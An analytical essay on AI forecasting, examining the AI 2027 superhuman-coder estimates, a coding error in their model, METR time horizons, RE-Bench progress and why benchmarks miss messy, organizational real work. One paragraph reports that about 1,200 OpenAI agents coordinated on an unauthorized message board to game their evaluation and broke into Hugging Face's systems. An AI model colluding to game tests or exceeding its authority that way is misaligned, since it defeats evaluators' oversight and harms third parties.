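Jurkovic gave more weight to the seven-month lag because longer tasks are more like the work at this milestone. But that figure depends on success rates of around 10%, where a few solved tasks can shift the date by months. He did not explain how he got from these numbers to his median of three months. Halving the seven months, to allow for skills the AI would already have, gives roughly that answer.

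FutureSearch's median of 18.3 months is several times longer. Its co-founder Dan Schwarz calls this the company's biggest disagreement with the AI 2027 forecasters. Developers train current systems on feedback from human raters, from models that imitate those raters, or from automatic tests. Schwarz doubts that best-of-K will help much without such feedback. He also doubts that AI will gain most of the necessary skill by learning to do longer tasks. If a software task takes a person six months, he argues, developers will struggle to spend much less than six months building an AI that can do it, because people may need that long to produce training examples or check the AI's output.

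This is a good reason to doubt a median of three months. But people can produce examples for many projects in parallel, so the argument supports a minimum of about six months for one round of training data. An estimate of 18 months would require expecting about three rounds, or some further obstacle.

Lifland shared part of this concern. He wrote that progress on easily graded tasks had repeatedly surprised him, while the effect on real work had been smaller than he would have expected. AI might keep improving on such tasks by trying many things and seeing what works, which would help much less with vague goals. FutureSearch's median falls well within his interval, so they differ mainly in how likely they think this scenario is.

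### FutureSearch's other disagreements

Feedback loops account for 14 of the months by which FutureSearch's forecast exceeds the average of Lifland's and Jurkovic's forecasts. Schwarz attributes most of the remaining months to three other gaps.

Engineering complexity adds eight months. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that the amount of code AI can handle will keep doubling, like the time horizon. FutureSearch's forecasters thought that changing 20,000 lines in a codebase of 500,000 was too different from existing benchmark tasks to rely on that assumption. If changes that large require new training methods, developers may need artificial examples of good ones, which FutureSearch expected to take a long time to get right.

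Cost and speed add another seven. Lifland and Jurkovic relied on Epoch AI's finding that the price of a given level of performance falls about 50-fold a year, and on a rapid fall in the number of tokens (units of text) a model needs for a task. FutureSearch expected prices to fall only about tenfold a year.

The allowance for unknown gaps adds ten months. Schwarz's leading candidate for such a gap is communication between agents. Even when people choose the research direction, a team of agents has to decide which approach to try first, divide the work and combine the results. Real engineers use much of their skill for this, and RE-Bench hardly tests it.

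### From months of progress to a date

The months in the table assume that AI progress continues at its 2024 pace, but Lifland and Jurkovic expected it to accelerate. They attributed half of AI progress to better algorithms and half to more computing power, and applied the acceleration only to the algorithmic half. They expected algorithmic progress to be 5% to 60% faster than in 2024 when a model saturates RE-Bench. With a superhuman coder, Lifland expected it to be 8.5 times as fast as in 2024, and Jurkovic expected 5.5 times. Between those two points, the speed rises as AI crosses a larger share of the gaps.

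The code for this step contained an error. The forecasters had meant to interpolate the extra speed, which is the multiplier minus 1. If the multiplier starts at 1.1 and ends at 8.5, the extra speed grows from 0.1 to 7.5, a factor of 75. Halfway through, the multiplier should be 1 + 0.1 × √75, or 1.87. The code interpolated the whole multiplier instead and got 1.1 × √7.73, or 3.06, so it overstated how much AI would help midway. With Lifland's 42.5 months and steady growth in computing power, the intended formula gives about 28 months of calendar time and the faulty one about 22.

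The critique by titotal exposed this problem by running the model backwards. The multiplier should approach 1 at earlier dates, when AI gave researchers less help. In the code it fell to about 0.6 in 2022, which would mean AI was slowing research down. According to *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, fixing the error would have delayed the median date for a superhuman coder by about nine months.

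In the simulation, computing power also grows half as fast from 2029, and the number of researchers grows more slowly from about 2028. The forecasters then subtract up to six months from the result, because companies have better models internally than the ones they have released.

| Forecast for a superhuman coder | Median from the model | 80% interval | Median after considering other factors |
|---|---|---|---|
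| Lifland, April 2025 | December 2028 | December 2025 to after 2050 | 2030 |
| Jurkovic, April 2025 | 2027 | 2025 to 2044 | 2028 |
| FutureSearch, April 2025 | January 2032 | 2026 to after 2050 | November 2033 |
| Lifland, May 2025 | March 2030 | February 2026 to 2095 | Not given |

Lifland's revision in May 2025 moved his median by 15 months without changing any of the gap sizes. The largest change was again the treatment of diminishing returns, which accounted for eight months. Slower growth in the number of researchers added four months. The May version still contained the coding error. If correcting it has the same effect here as in the time-horizon method, Lifland's median becomes December 2030.

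This sensitivity is a weakness of the whole approach. Corrections to the modelling of how AI speeds up research moved the forecast by about as much as the entire difficulty gap in Lifland's estimate. Another objection, from titotal, is that nobody can test the gap sizes against data, since they describe technology that does not exist yet. The AI Futures Project accepts that its forecasts depend heavily on judgement, but argues that a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone, and that publishing the model allowed critics to find its mistakes.

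### Gaps that nobody has listed

Another critic of AI 2027 objected that forecasts of this kind have failed before because people are bad at judging which abilities a job requires, and so discover new gaps once AI has closed the old ones. A member of the forecasting team replied that with earlier benchmarks, it was usually clearer that an AI with a top score would still be far from able to do such work. But he accepted chess as a warning, since people once thought mastering it would require general intelligence.

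The forecasters made a small allowance for unknown gaps, equal to 13% of Lifland's total, 9% of Jurkovic's and 20% of FutureSearch's. Lifland's four listed gaps that make tasks harder (engineering complexity, feedback loops, parallel projects and specialization) add up to 12.1 months. If the unlisted gaps were as large as those four combined, his total would grow by only 6.6 months, because it already includes the allowance. More gaps of the same size would not change the forecast much. The objection is more serious if a missing ability improves far more slowly than the ones that benchmarks measure.

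A commenter on an early sketch of the method pointed out that developers train models on whatever they can measure, so the remaining gaps are in abilities that are hard to measure. This makes recent benchmark progress a biased guide to how quickly those gaps will close. The commenter expected to lose a coding contest to Claude 3.7 Sonnet but did not think the model could do their job for even an hour, and found it hard to say exactly what was missing.

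This applies to Lifland's estimate for engineering complexity, which uses the doubling time of METR's benchmark, and to Jurkovic's for feedback loops, which uses months of progress on RE-Bench. The wide intervals leave some room for error, since Lifland's upper bound for feedback loops is 45 months. But the medians depend on unmeasured abilities improving at nearly the same pace as measured ones.

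Critics also noticed that the list leaves out the ability to come up with new research ideas. The forecasters replied that a superhuman coder doesn't need it, and their definition does exclude choosing what to research. The omission would matter more in a forecast of when AI will automate research as a whole.

### RE-Bench since the forecast

The best average score on RE-Bench rose from 0.61 at the end of 2024 to 1.13 at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 1.13 across five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have done better if tested. In a survey early in 2025, the median forecaster had predicted 1.1. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that two members of the AI 2027 team, Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, did worse on this question than on any other, compared with other forecasters, because they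 expected faster progress.

A logistic curve through these two scores, with a ceiling of 2.0, reaches 1.5 around October 2026. If the ceiling is instead 1.82, Epoch AI's estimate of the highest possible average, the curve reaches 1.5 about a month later. Two points are weak evidence for a curve, but both dates agree with the original prediction of 2026.

Pass rates have risen even faster. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench*, a table based on METR's published logs, lists pass rates of 3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 38% for GPT-5, 62% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 97% for Claude Opus 4.6. But a pass only requires matching the average person after about eight hours of work, which is far easier than averaging a score of 1.5. Pass rates and average scores can also differ a lot. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, passed only 35% of its runs. Opus 4.6 almost always does as well as a typical professional on these tasks,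 but its pass rate is not enough to tell whether it has saturated the benchmark as Lifland and Jurkovic defined it.

It is harder to tell whether any model has reached the first milestone after saturation. The milestone requires 80% success on projects of about a month, but METR considers even 50% horizons unreliable above 16 hours. Lifland and Jurkovic foresaw that no existing benchmark could show whether an AI had crossed their gaps, because a model at that level would already have saturated every benchmark.

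Evidence on the pace of progress is mixed. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that METR's 80% horizon had grown 1.04 times as fast as in a typical simulation run that produces a superhuman coder in March 2027. In that run, the 80% horizon is about three working weeks by the end of 2026, close to the first milestone. Across all the quantities the Project could grade, however, progress was at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, and the uplift to companies' AI software research was behind schedule. If the later gaps take longer to cross than Lifland and Jurkovic estimated, uplift would be expected to lag even while the benchmark trend stayed on schedule. But the Project attributes the lag mainly to having overestimated uplift at the start of 2025, which would also explain the result without any change to the gaps.

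## The view that real work is hard in ways benchmarks leave out

Sceptics think benchmarks and jobs demand different abilities, and that AI can gain one set without the other. They would therefore expect the uplift to AI companies' research to lag behind the benchmark trend. If they are right, k has no stable value for a forecaster to measure.

Suppose a model with a 300-minute horizon, which succeeds on 80% of one-hour benchmark tasks, succeeds on only 40% of one-hour real tasks. A constant k of 8 would explain the gap. So would an obstacle that is absent from the benchmark, if half of the real tasks contain it and the model never gets past it. The two explanations fit today's results equally well, but they predict different success rates on real tasks once the benchmark horizon has doubled six times, which takes two years at four months per doubling.

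| Success on one-hour tasks | Today | After six doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark tasks | 80% | 99% |
| Real tasks, if k is 8 | 40% | 96% |
| Real tasks, if half contain an untested obstacle | 40% | 50% |

### How designers choose tasks and make them hard

Benchmark designers want tasks that separate good models from better ones, so they avoid tasks that every model will fail for years. The METR note of January 2026 acknowledges that METR, like most benchmark developers, mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but may manage in one to two years. This selection favors tasks on which progress will be fast. If AI will soon learn half of the tasks in a job and the designer picks only from that half, scores can go from 0 to 100% while the AI learns only half the job. The note treats this bias as a possibility and does not estimate its size, which would be hard to do. METR has no rigid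 criteria for adding tasks to its suite, so nobody can say exactly which population of tasks a horizon describes.

Grading requirements further limit which tasks a benchmark can include. *Good Benchmarks* (Bercovich, 2026) sets out rules for tasks in Terminal Bench, where agents work by typing commands into a computer. A program must be able to tell right solutions from wrong ones almost without error. The task description must be complete enough that if two experts each wrote a grading program from it, both programs would accept the same solutions. The task can't rely on live outside services. Bercovich would reject a request like "make this game more fun", although a game studio might well give an employee that job.

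Bercovich also insists that tasks be realistic, meaning that somebody must get paid to do them. Most of the first Terminal Bench tasks came from problems that contributors had faced at work, but the contributors had to convert those problems to the benchmark's format. Someone who meets such a problem at work has to find out what is wrong and decide what would count as fixing it. In a task that meets Bercovich's rules, the task's author has already decided what counts as a fix and written it down.

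Some benchmark authors make tasks difficult in a way that has little to do with real work. According to Bercovich, many start with instructions that a model can follow and delete words until it fails. He thinks this doesn't really make a task hard, and he suggests putting the missing detail back to check. If the task then goes from very hard to very easy, he says, it was only testing whether the model knew one fact. An employee who lacks a fact can usually ask someone, but a model in a sealed test environment may have nobody to ask and nowhere to look. Tasks like this could make AI seem worse than it would be at work. Benchmarks can therefore overstate or understate how well AI would do at work, and neither kind of task tests whether an AI can find out what people want.

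Benchmarks favour tasks that a program can grade, and AI companies train their models on the same kind of task, so benchmarks sample heavily from the part of work where AI improves fastest. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) measured how uneven the sampling is. They used language models to match tasks from 43 agent benchmarks to the US government's catalogue of occupations and work activities, and checked a sample by hand. The tasks cluster in computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of US employment. Management gets 1.4% of the benchmark examples, although 88% of its work is digital, and law gets 0.3%. The researchers think benchmark designers choose tasks more for methodological convenience than for economic value.

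A forecaster who cares only about AI research can discount part of this mismatch, since much of that research is programming. The neglect of particular skills is more relevant, because benchmarks mostly test getting information and working with computers. They barely cover interaction with other people, which most jobs require, including research jobs.

### Why hour-long horizons had not automated hour-long jobs

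In May 2025 the best models had time horizons of about an hour. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, asked why these models had not automated more work. Most emails take less than an hour to write, and models could already write plausible ones, yet people still wrote their own.

Part of Ho's answer is that horizons depend heavily on the kind of task. He cites his colleague Tamay Besiroglu, who applied the method to chess and found that programs of the early 1990s would have had horizons of hours or days. Those horizons would be a poor guide to when computers could do office work. Ho also points to OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, on which the best systems at the time scored a little over 40%. People scored about 73%, typically taking under two minutes per task.

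He also went through emails he had received and asked what would have stopped an AI from answering them. To answer one about a possible job, it would need to know whether he was interested and when he was free. To follow up on a project, it would need to know what he and the sender had said in an earlier conversation. To answer a request for advice on working in his field, it would need experience of working at Epoch. In each case the AI would have lacked information that Ho already had.

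Splitting work into smaller pieces doesn't remove this problem. People can in principle divide any task into one-second steps, but Ho finds it absurd to conclude that an AI able to do every one-second task could automate the whole economy. His reasons are that each step depends on the ones before it and that it becomes hard to tell which step caused a failure.

But missing context is partly a problem of access. An assistant with access to Ho's calendar can check when he is free. Giving an AI access to what people say in person would take more effort, because an employer would have to record their conversations, which raises privacy and security problems. Ho's examples show that a model with an hour-long horizon may fail at a ten-minute email, but with better access some of those failures would disappear without any improvement in the model.

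### Why a small task suite can't show 99% reliability

Ho's remaining explanation is reliability. He argues that many real tasks need a success rate of 95% or more, although he doesn't know the right figure in general. He extended METR's curve and estimated that a model with a one-hour horizon at 50% success would have a horizon of less than a minute at 99%.

His calculation uses odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Going from 50% to 80% success raises the odds from 1 to 4, and METR found that it also shortens the horizon about fourfold. At 99% success the odds are 99, so the horizon should be about 100 times shorter than at 50%, or 36 seconds.

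This result depends on the shape of the curve in a region with little data. METR's curve has only two parameters, the horizon h and the steepness b, so a small error in b has a large effect at high success rates. For a model with a 300-minute horizon, raising b from 0.6 to 0.8 increases the 80% horizon from 60 to 90 minutes, but it increases the 99% horizon from 1.5 to 5.6 minutes.

Analysts disagree even about the 80% horizon. METR (2026) found in March that using other reasonable curves could double the 80% horizons of recent models. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis of the same data, argues that METR's figures are instead too high by roughly a factor of ten, because they describe a task of typical difficulty and ignore how much difficulty varies between tasks.

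More attempts at the same tasks would not reveal whether a model fails on kinds of task that the suite lacks. The METR note estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length. A model that fails on 5% of tasks of eight hours or more still has about a 20% chance of passing all 31 such tasks in METR's 2026 suite (0.95³¹ ≈ 0.20). With 300 tasks, a model that fails on 2% would have about a 0.2% chance of passing them all.

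Faulty tasks also limit the scores a model can get. If 2% of a benchmark's tasks reject correct answers, a perfect model scores 98%, and its measured 99% horizon is zero. The audit of SWE-bench Verified described earlier found faults in at least 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems. A model that failed all 82 could score at most about 84%.

An average score also doesn't show whether failures are predictable. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure this by running each task several times and averaging (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds on half the tasks and always fails on the rest scores 1, while one that succeeds in half its runs of every task scores 0. Both have an average success rate of 50%, but a user can learn which tasks to give the first agent and has to check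 every result from the second. GPT-5 would score at least 0.67 on tasks of around two hours, because it always succeeded on a third of them and always failed on another third.

To measure reliability, Rabanser and colleagues combined this measure with others, such as how well an agent copes with reworded instructions and whether its stated confidence matches its results. Across 15 models released over two years, reliability improved only slightly, while accuracy rose much more. This is direct evidence that reliability, which employers need, can improve more slowly than benchmark scores, though it comes from only two benchmarks.

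High reliability isn't always necessary, and people often fall short of it too. Ho notes that METR's human testers succeeded on only about half of the hour-long tasks, although some gave up early or lacked the expertise. Organizations cope with human error by checking work. An AI that fails one time in five may still be useful where its work is easy to check, as with a short experiment that anyone can rerun.

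### GDPval and the streetlight

Designers can make benchmark tasks more like real work, as OpenAI did with GDPval. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) built tasks for 44 occupations from the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. It found that the best models' work was approaching the experts' in quality. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 had matched the experts.

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) argues that GDPval failed as a leading indicator because AI had matched the experts without much effect on the economy. It compares benchmark designers, who measure progress where measuring is easy, to someone searching under a streetlight. But GDPval was only four months old at the time. A leading indicator should move before the thing it predicts, and companies need time to adopt new tools, so the small economic effect was weak evidence against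 GDPval.

The essay's own test is more informative. The author gave AI agents three tasks from work at Epoch, spending 30 to 60 minutes on each, and judged whether the results were good enough to use.

| Task | Result in early 2026 | Chance of success by end of 2026 | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the website for an economic model with over 40 parameters | A working site with wrong results and missing features | 10% | Late 2027 |
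| Write an article from supplied data, with two rounds of comments | A readable draft with so many small errors that starting again was easier | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Move a finished article from Google Docs to two websites | Main text copied to one site, with invented footnotes | 10% | Mid-2028 |

These are one person's judgements of three tasks, but they suggest that the gap differs by type of work. Moving an article takes the author about two hours. GPT-5 had passed a two-hour horizon on METR's tasks by August 2025, so even odds in mid-2028 imply a lag of almost three years. At seven months per doubling, this lag gives a k of about 29, not far below METR's factor of 40 to 100 for computer use. The author expects ordinary progress to close this gap, because computer-use horizons are growing at about the usual rate.

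Writing the article fits a constant k less well. The author finds writing it much easier than rebuilding the website, but expects AI to take longer to learn to do it and sees no trend to extrapolate. Developers can't easily train AI to write well because good writing is hard to define, and they have less to gain from improving its writing than its coding.

Even if AI succeeded at all three tasks, it would not have taken the author's job. If AI learned to prepare good questions for Epoch's podcast, the staff's work would shift to asking follow-up questions during the recording. The author thinks such shifts can go on for a surprisingly long time, and that forecasters who reduce a job to a single task will predict its automation too early. Still, the author expects AI to do large parts of the job between 2027 and 2029 and the rest a handful of years later, which would make this a delay of several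 years rather than a permanent limit.

### Technical and organizational difficulty

*Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) uses organization theory to describe what even realistic benchmarks leave out. Technical difficulty is how hard a task is when the worker already has the goal, the inputs and the authority to act. Organizational difficulty arises when the worker has to obtain these from other people or reconcile conflicting versions of them.

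Their main example is a human resources employee who must determine the service dates of a group of staff after a merger. The calculation may be trivial, but the correct answer could depend on a handbook, the merger agreement, an outside consultant, a benefits administrator and former employees. Some sources may contradict each other, some information may be confidential, and a deadline affects whom to ask first. Solving a complex engineering problem from a complete specification, by contrast, is technically hard but organizationally simple. Making a model better at the engineering problem won't necessarily make it better at finding the service dates.

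Barres and colleagues then checked how many of 522 prominent benchmarks include organizational conditions. They took the benchmarks from two industry indices, award-winning or highlighted conference papers, and the documents that AI companies publish with new models. Only 118, or 23%, are said to include any of six kinds of condition, and 60 of those just one.

| Condition | What makes the work harder | Benchmarks that claim it |
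|---|---|---|
| Task interdependence | The task depends on other activities | 19 |
| Information structure | Different people or systems hold the information, or sources conflict | 66 |
| Authority structure | Someone else must decide or approve | 27 |
| Temporal structure | Deadlines, waiting and the order of events matter | 34 |
| Incentive structure | Other people have different goals | 44 |
| Environmental dynamism | Conditions change during the work | 45 |

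Colleagues rarely appear in the benchmarks. Of the 66 benchmarks with information structure, only four have colleagues who hold the necessary knowledge, and of the 19 with task interdependence, only two involve colleagues in an organization. GDPval claims none of the six conditions, and neither does the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance projects. Both use real professional work, but they give the AI all the materials at the start and have it work alone.

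Claude Opus 5.5 coded the benchmarks from the papers that describe them. It had to support each positive finding with a quotation, but it did not examine the tasks, so it may have missed conditions that a paper doesn't mention. Two of the four authors, Victor Barres and Aden Barton, work for Mercor, which supplies AI developers with expert-made training data and evaluations. Mercor could profit from demand for new kinds of benchmark.

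Tests of organizational conditions exist and are becoming more common, but the best-known benchmarks mostly lack them. Only one of the 49 benchmarks published before 2023 is described as having such a condition, compared with 42 of the 129 published in 2026, though part of the increase comes from changes in what the indices track. In a separate sample of 523 benchmarks that concern organizations or games, 77% are described as having at least one.

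### Does missing from benchmarks mean hard for AI?

The count of 118 shows how little we can learn about organizational work from the best-known benchmarks. It doesn't show that models are bad at such work, and Barres and colleagues don't claim it does. The obstacle in the worked example would hold AI back only if models failed at these things and kept failing as they improved elsewhere.

τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, provides some evidence that agents struggle when they have to work with people. Agents succeed substantially less often when they have to guide a user through part of the task than when they act alone. But a language model plays the user, and researchers don't yet know how well such simulations stand in for people.

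Other results suggest that ability carries over from benchmarks to real-world tasks. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) compares tasks built from real-world records, such as accident reports, with tasks adapted from existing benchmarks and datasets. Scores on the two sets correlate at 0.99 across 24 entries, and the adapted tasks are harder by an average of 10.4 points. Negotiation is an exception, since the leading models do no better at it than the average model. However, both sets share one test's format and scoring, so the correlation can't show how models do on work that nobody has turned into a test.

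AI agents can also coordinate on a large scale. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents used an unauthorized message board to work together to try to game their evaluation, and they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Barres and colleagues distinguish the ability to navigate an organization from appropriate conduct within it. The agents showed considerable ability of this kind, but their conduct was very poor. Employers need both ability and good conduct, so an agent that coordinates well but ignores limits on its authority would still need close supervision.

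Employers can also change the work. An AI company could write down its decisions, give agents access to its records, and let them run experiments up to a set cost without approval. Each change would turn an organizational difficulty into a technical one. Ho observes that automation has often required this kind of reorganization, which takes time but no new AI abilities.

Barres and colleagues doubt that reorganization would remove the problem entirely. If agents replaced most of the staff, they would still have to work out which agent has the relevant knowledge and which has the authority to decide. Faster work could even make coordination harder, because plans would change more often. But people face the same problems and solve them well enough to run companies.

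Naam looks for the answer in company data on real engineering work, but controlled tests could also help. Barres and colleagues propose keeping the technical task roughly the same while varying the organizational conditions around it, as τ²-bench does with its user. Researchers could repeat such a test on several generations of models. If the drop in success caused by those conditions shrank, that would suggest a delay. If it stayed the same while scores on the technical task approached 100%, that would suggest an obstacle that longer time horizons do not remove.

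## Messy tasks and other kinds of work: a fixed gap or a growing one?

Studying METR's existing tasks is simpler than running new controlled tests to find out whether the gap is fixed or growing. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues scored these tasks for messiness and checked whether models improved as fast on the messier ones as on the cleaner ones.

### How METR measured messiness

Two contractors and a researcher marked which of the 16 features of messiness each HCAST and RE-Bench task had.

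| Kind of difficulty | Features |
|---|---|
| Goals and checking | The instructions leave out part of what counts; a useful result must meet unstated requirements; a program alone can't score the work; the worker has no ready-made way to check an answer |
| Mistakes and resources | A resource can run out; the worker can't easily return to the starting state; an early mistake can permanently lower the score |
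| Surroundings | The environment changes by itself; it is hard to tell the effects of one's own actions from other causes; opponents exploit weaknesses; the work needs real-time coordination |
| Demands on the worker | Finding out new information; coping with an unusual situation; modifying one's own tools; permanently improving one's own abilities |
| Origin | The task comes from real life or represents a complete real task, and nobody has simplified it |

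Two of the hardest tasks for their length show how such features add difficulty. In both, the model has to work out a hidden function and can test only a limited number of guesses. Models often couldn't tell whether their answers were right.

The average task scored 3.2 for messiness, and none scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15, so the work that matters most in forecasts of research automation is messier than any task they measured.

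On HCAST, each extra point of messiness lowered the success rate by about 8%, compared with what the task's length predicted. The formula for the difficulty gap can roughly convert this into an effect on the horizon. With b = 0.6 and a success rate near 50%, doubling a task's length lowers the success rate by about 15 percentage points. If a point of messiness lowers it by 8.1 percentage points, that point is equivalent to 0.54 doublings. A research paper is 5.8 to 11.8 points messier than the average METR task, which is equivalent to 3.1 to 6.4 doublings, or a k of about 9 to 80. At four months per doubling, the delay would be one to two years.

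This calculation extends a straight line far beyond the data. The 8% may be a share of the predicted success rate rather than percentage points, because Kwa and colleagues describe the measure both ways. If so, k would be about 3 to 9.

### Growth on messier and cleaner tasks

Kwa and colleagues found no sign that messiness slowed progress. Between January 2023 and May 2025, success rates on tasks of under an hour rose by 40 percentage points in both the messier and the cleaner half. Progress on the messier half did not level off.

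But equal rises in percentage points don't guarantee equal growth in the horizon. Suppose success rose from 20% to 60% on the messier tasks and from 50% to 90% on the cleaner ones. With b = 0.6, the horizon would have doubled 3.0 times over those 28 months on the messier tasks (once every 9.4 months) and 3.7 times on the cleaner ones (once every 7.6 months), and k would have grown by about 60%. If success on the cleaner tasks had instead risen from 40% to 80%, both horizons would have grown equally fast. The result counts against a large difference in growth, but a modest one could easily have gone unnoticed.

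The experiment was also small. HCAST and RE-Bench contributed about 100 tasks, roughly 50 in each half, and few of them were long. *How to game the METR plot* objects that large claims about AI progress rest on 14 of METR's longer tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of the tasks of one to two hours but on none of those between two and four hours, and these few results largely determined its 59-minute horizon. If 14 tasks split evenly by messiness, each half would have seven, and one task would change the success rate by 14 percentage points. Seven tasks are too few to measure growth on long, messy tasks, which most resemble research.

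The larger suite that METR used in 2026 has a similar problem. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) notes that about 230 tasks have to cover lengths from one second to over 20 hours. The topics and level of messiness that happen to be common at a given length therefore affect the results, often by a factor of two in either direction.

The models are also old, ranging from the first GPT-4, released in March 2023, to o3 and o4-mini, released in April 2025. The best of them, o3, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. A gap that appears only on projects of several days would not have shown up in this experiment.

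Messier tasks also tended to be longer, and very few short tasks were very messy. This makes the effects of length and messiness hard to separate, but it also means that METR's main trend already includes some of the difficulty that messiness adds. As horizons grew from minutes to hours, models had to handle messier tasks to stay on the trend. A forecaster who subtracts a separate penalty for messiness may count part of it twice.

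Kwa and colleagues chose features for the score that they expected to trouble the models of the time, and they warn that adjustments based on it will work less well for models released much earlier or later. If each point on the score lowers future models' success rates by less, those models may only have learned to handle the listed features while still failing at others.

One small experiment shows how poorly messiness can predict the difficulty of a particular task. Kwa and colleagues took a task in which the model searches a set of research documents for a fact and made it messier by replacing the file and folder names with meaningless ones and removing the report's name from the instructions. People then took 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched for "AR report", found nothing because the document was called "ARA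 report", and guessed. Without the misleading name in its instructions, it searched more widely.

### Should the messier half have been the headline?

In an essay for Transformer, Nathan Witkin argues that METR's headline result should have been how models performed on the messier half of its tasks. He points out that no model succeeded on more than 30% of them, and that METR itself regards messiness as one of the main differences between its tasks and hard real ones. METR did not comment before the essay came out.

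The 30% figure reflects length as well as messiness, because the messier tasks are also longer. Jurkovic, using the same experiment for the AI 2027 forecast, put the best success rate on messier tasks of under an hour at about 60%. The messier half would also be a poor substitute for real work, since even its messiest tasks scored lower for messiness than a research paper would.

Witkin's criticism is strongest against people who read a two-hour horizon as proof that AI can do two-hour jobs. It is weaker against a forecast based on the growth rate, which METR's author defended in January 2026 while accepting that METR's tasks are cleaner and need less background knowledge than real work.

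Witkin disputes this defence too, arguing that the growth rate is reliable only if the errors affect short and long tasks equally, which he thinks they don't. He traced 35 of the 46 HCAST task families in METR's study and found that 21 consisted of tasks that were public or had public solutions. Models may have seen these in training, and if newer models had seen more of them, part of the measured growth would be memorization. Witkin doesn't show that this happened, but comparing messier and cleaner tasks couldn't reveal it.

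His other argument is that the people METR timed often worked outside their specialities, and he expects that specialists would save the most time on long tasks. If specialists needed as long as METR's testers for a one-minute task but only 48 minutes for a task that took the testers eight hours, the two tasks would be 5.6 doublings apart instead of 8.9. Models that took the same number of years to progress from the short task to the long one would then have a doubling time 1.6 times as long, or about 11 months instead of seven.

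### Outsiders, maintainers and the yardstick

METR's test on its own code gives some evidence on this. Kwa and colleagues gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 five recent issues that staff had needed to fix, with one of them split in two. The code's maintainers graded the solutions by hand, giving 1 to a solution they could merge (add to the code) as it was, 0.75 to one with only trivial faults, 0.25 to one that needed small changes first, and 0 to one that needed fundamental rework. Outside contractors also attempted four of the issues.

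| Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | Ratio | Average score: GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 16 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| 5 minutes | 69 minutes (slightly different version) | 14 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 19 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 minutes | 113 minutes (needed changes) | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 minutes | No attempt | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
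| 235 minutes | No attempt | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The models did much worse than expected from a maintainer's times, but about as well as expected from the contractors' times. The third issue, for example, involved writing simple comments in ten files. A maintainer needed less than five minutes, while the models failed in nearly all of about 30 attempts. Measured by contractor time, as METR usually does, it was a 93-minute task. That was well beyond all three models, so they were expected to fail.

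An employer with experienced staff therefore has to divide the horizon by roughly 5 to 18, so o1's 39-minute horizon becomes two to eight minutes of a maintainer's work. *Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks* concludes that METR measures the wrong thing. Most programmers know the code they work on, so a forecast of when AI will take over their jobs should compare AI with people who have that knowledge, on tasks that require it. METR instead chose tasks that need little background, which makes the comparison fairer but the tasks less like a job.

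This is a good argument about the size of k. Whether k grows is a separate matter, and the few data available suggest that this part of the gap shrinks as tasks get longer. The contractors took 14 to 19 times as long on the five-minute issues but about six times as long on the 20-minute issue. (The last ratio is probably too low, because that contractor's solution still needed changes.)

SWE-bench Verified shows the same pattern. Annotators had estimated how long each problem would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. Kwa and colleagues had outsiders attempt four problems from the shortest category, estimated at under 15 minutes. The outsiders averaged 33 minutes, about eight times the four minutes that METR used as the typical estimate for this category. On two problems estimated at one to four hours, outsiders averaged 132 minutes, close to the typical estimate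 of 120.

Using the estimates for people who know the code also makes growth look faster. For models released in 2024, the horizon doubled about every 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 50 seconds on SWE-bench Verified and 6.4 minutes on METR's tasks, while o1 had horizons of 51 and 39 minutes. This is the opposite of what Witkin expects. But only ten contractor-timed tasks support the pattern, and none of them took more than a few hours. On a project lasting months, knowing what colleagues have tried and decided could matter more than knowing the code.

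The agreement between models and contractors may also be partly a coincidence. The contractors often had to look up what a program or statistical method did. The models didn't have this problem, but they had trouble navigating the larger codebase. A company that gives its AI better notes on the code might therefore close much of the gap without changing the model, but the notes wouldn't help with tasks where contractors were slow for other reasons.

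### Computer use and driving

The gap can also come from the kind of work rather than from messiness or missing background. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* notes that it can favor AI too, since AI can quickly find information in texts that would take most people days to read. In METR's 2025 comparison of nine benchmarks, the gap for visual computer use looked large but fixed, with time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter than in software and reasoning but growing about as fast.

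Inaccurate mouse clicks explain part of the shortfall. The paper introducing OSWorld, the benchmark of simple computer tasks, attributes 75% of the failures it examined to them. But horizons were also short on WebArena, where models can read a web page's underlying text instead of looking at the screen. METR's figures for OSWorld are rough. METR had only overall scores, so it assumed that success fell with task length as steeply as on its own tasks, and it took human times from recorded demonstrations.

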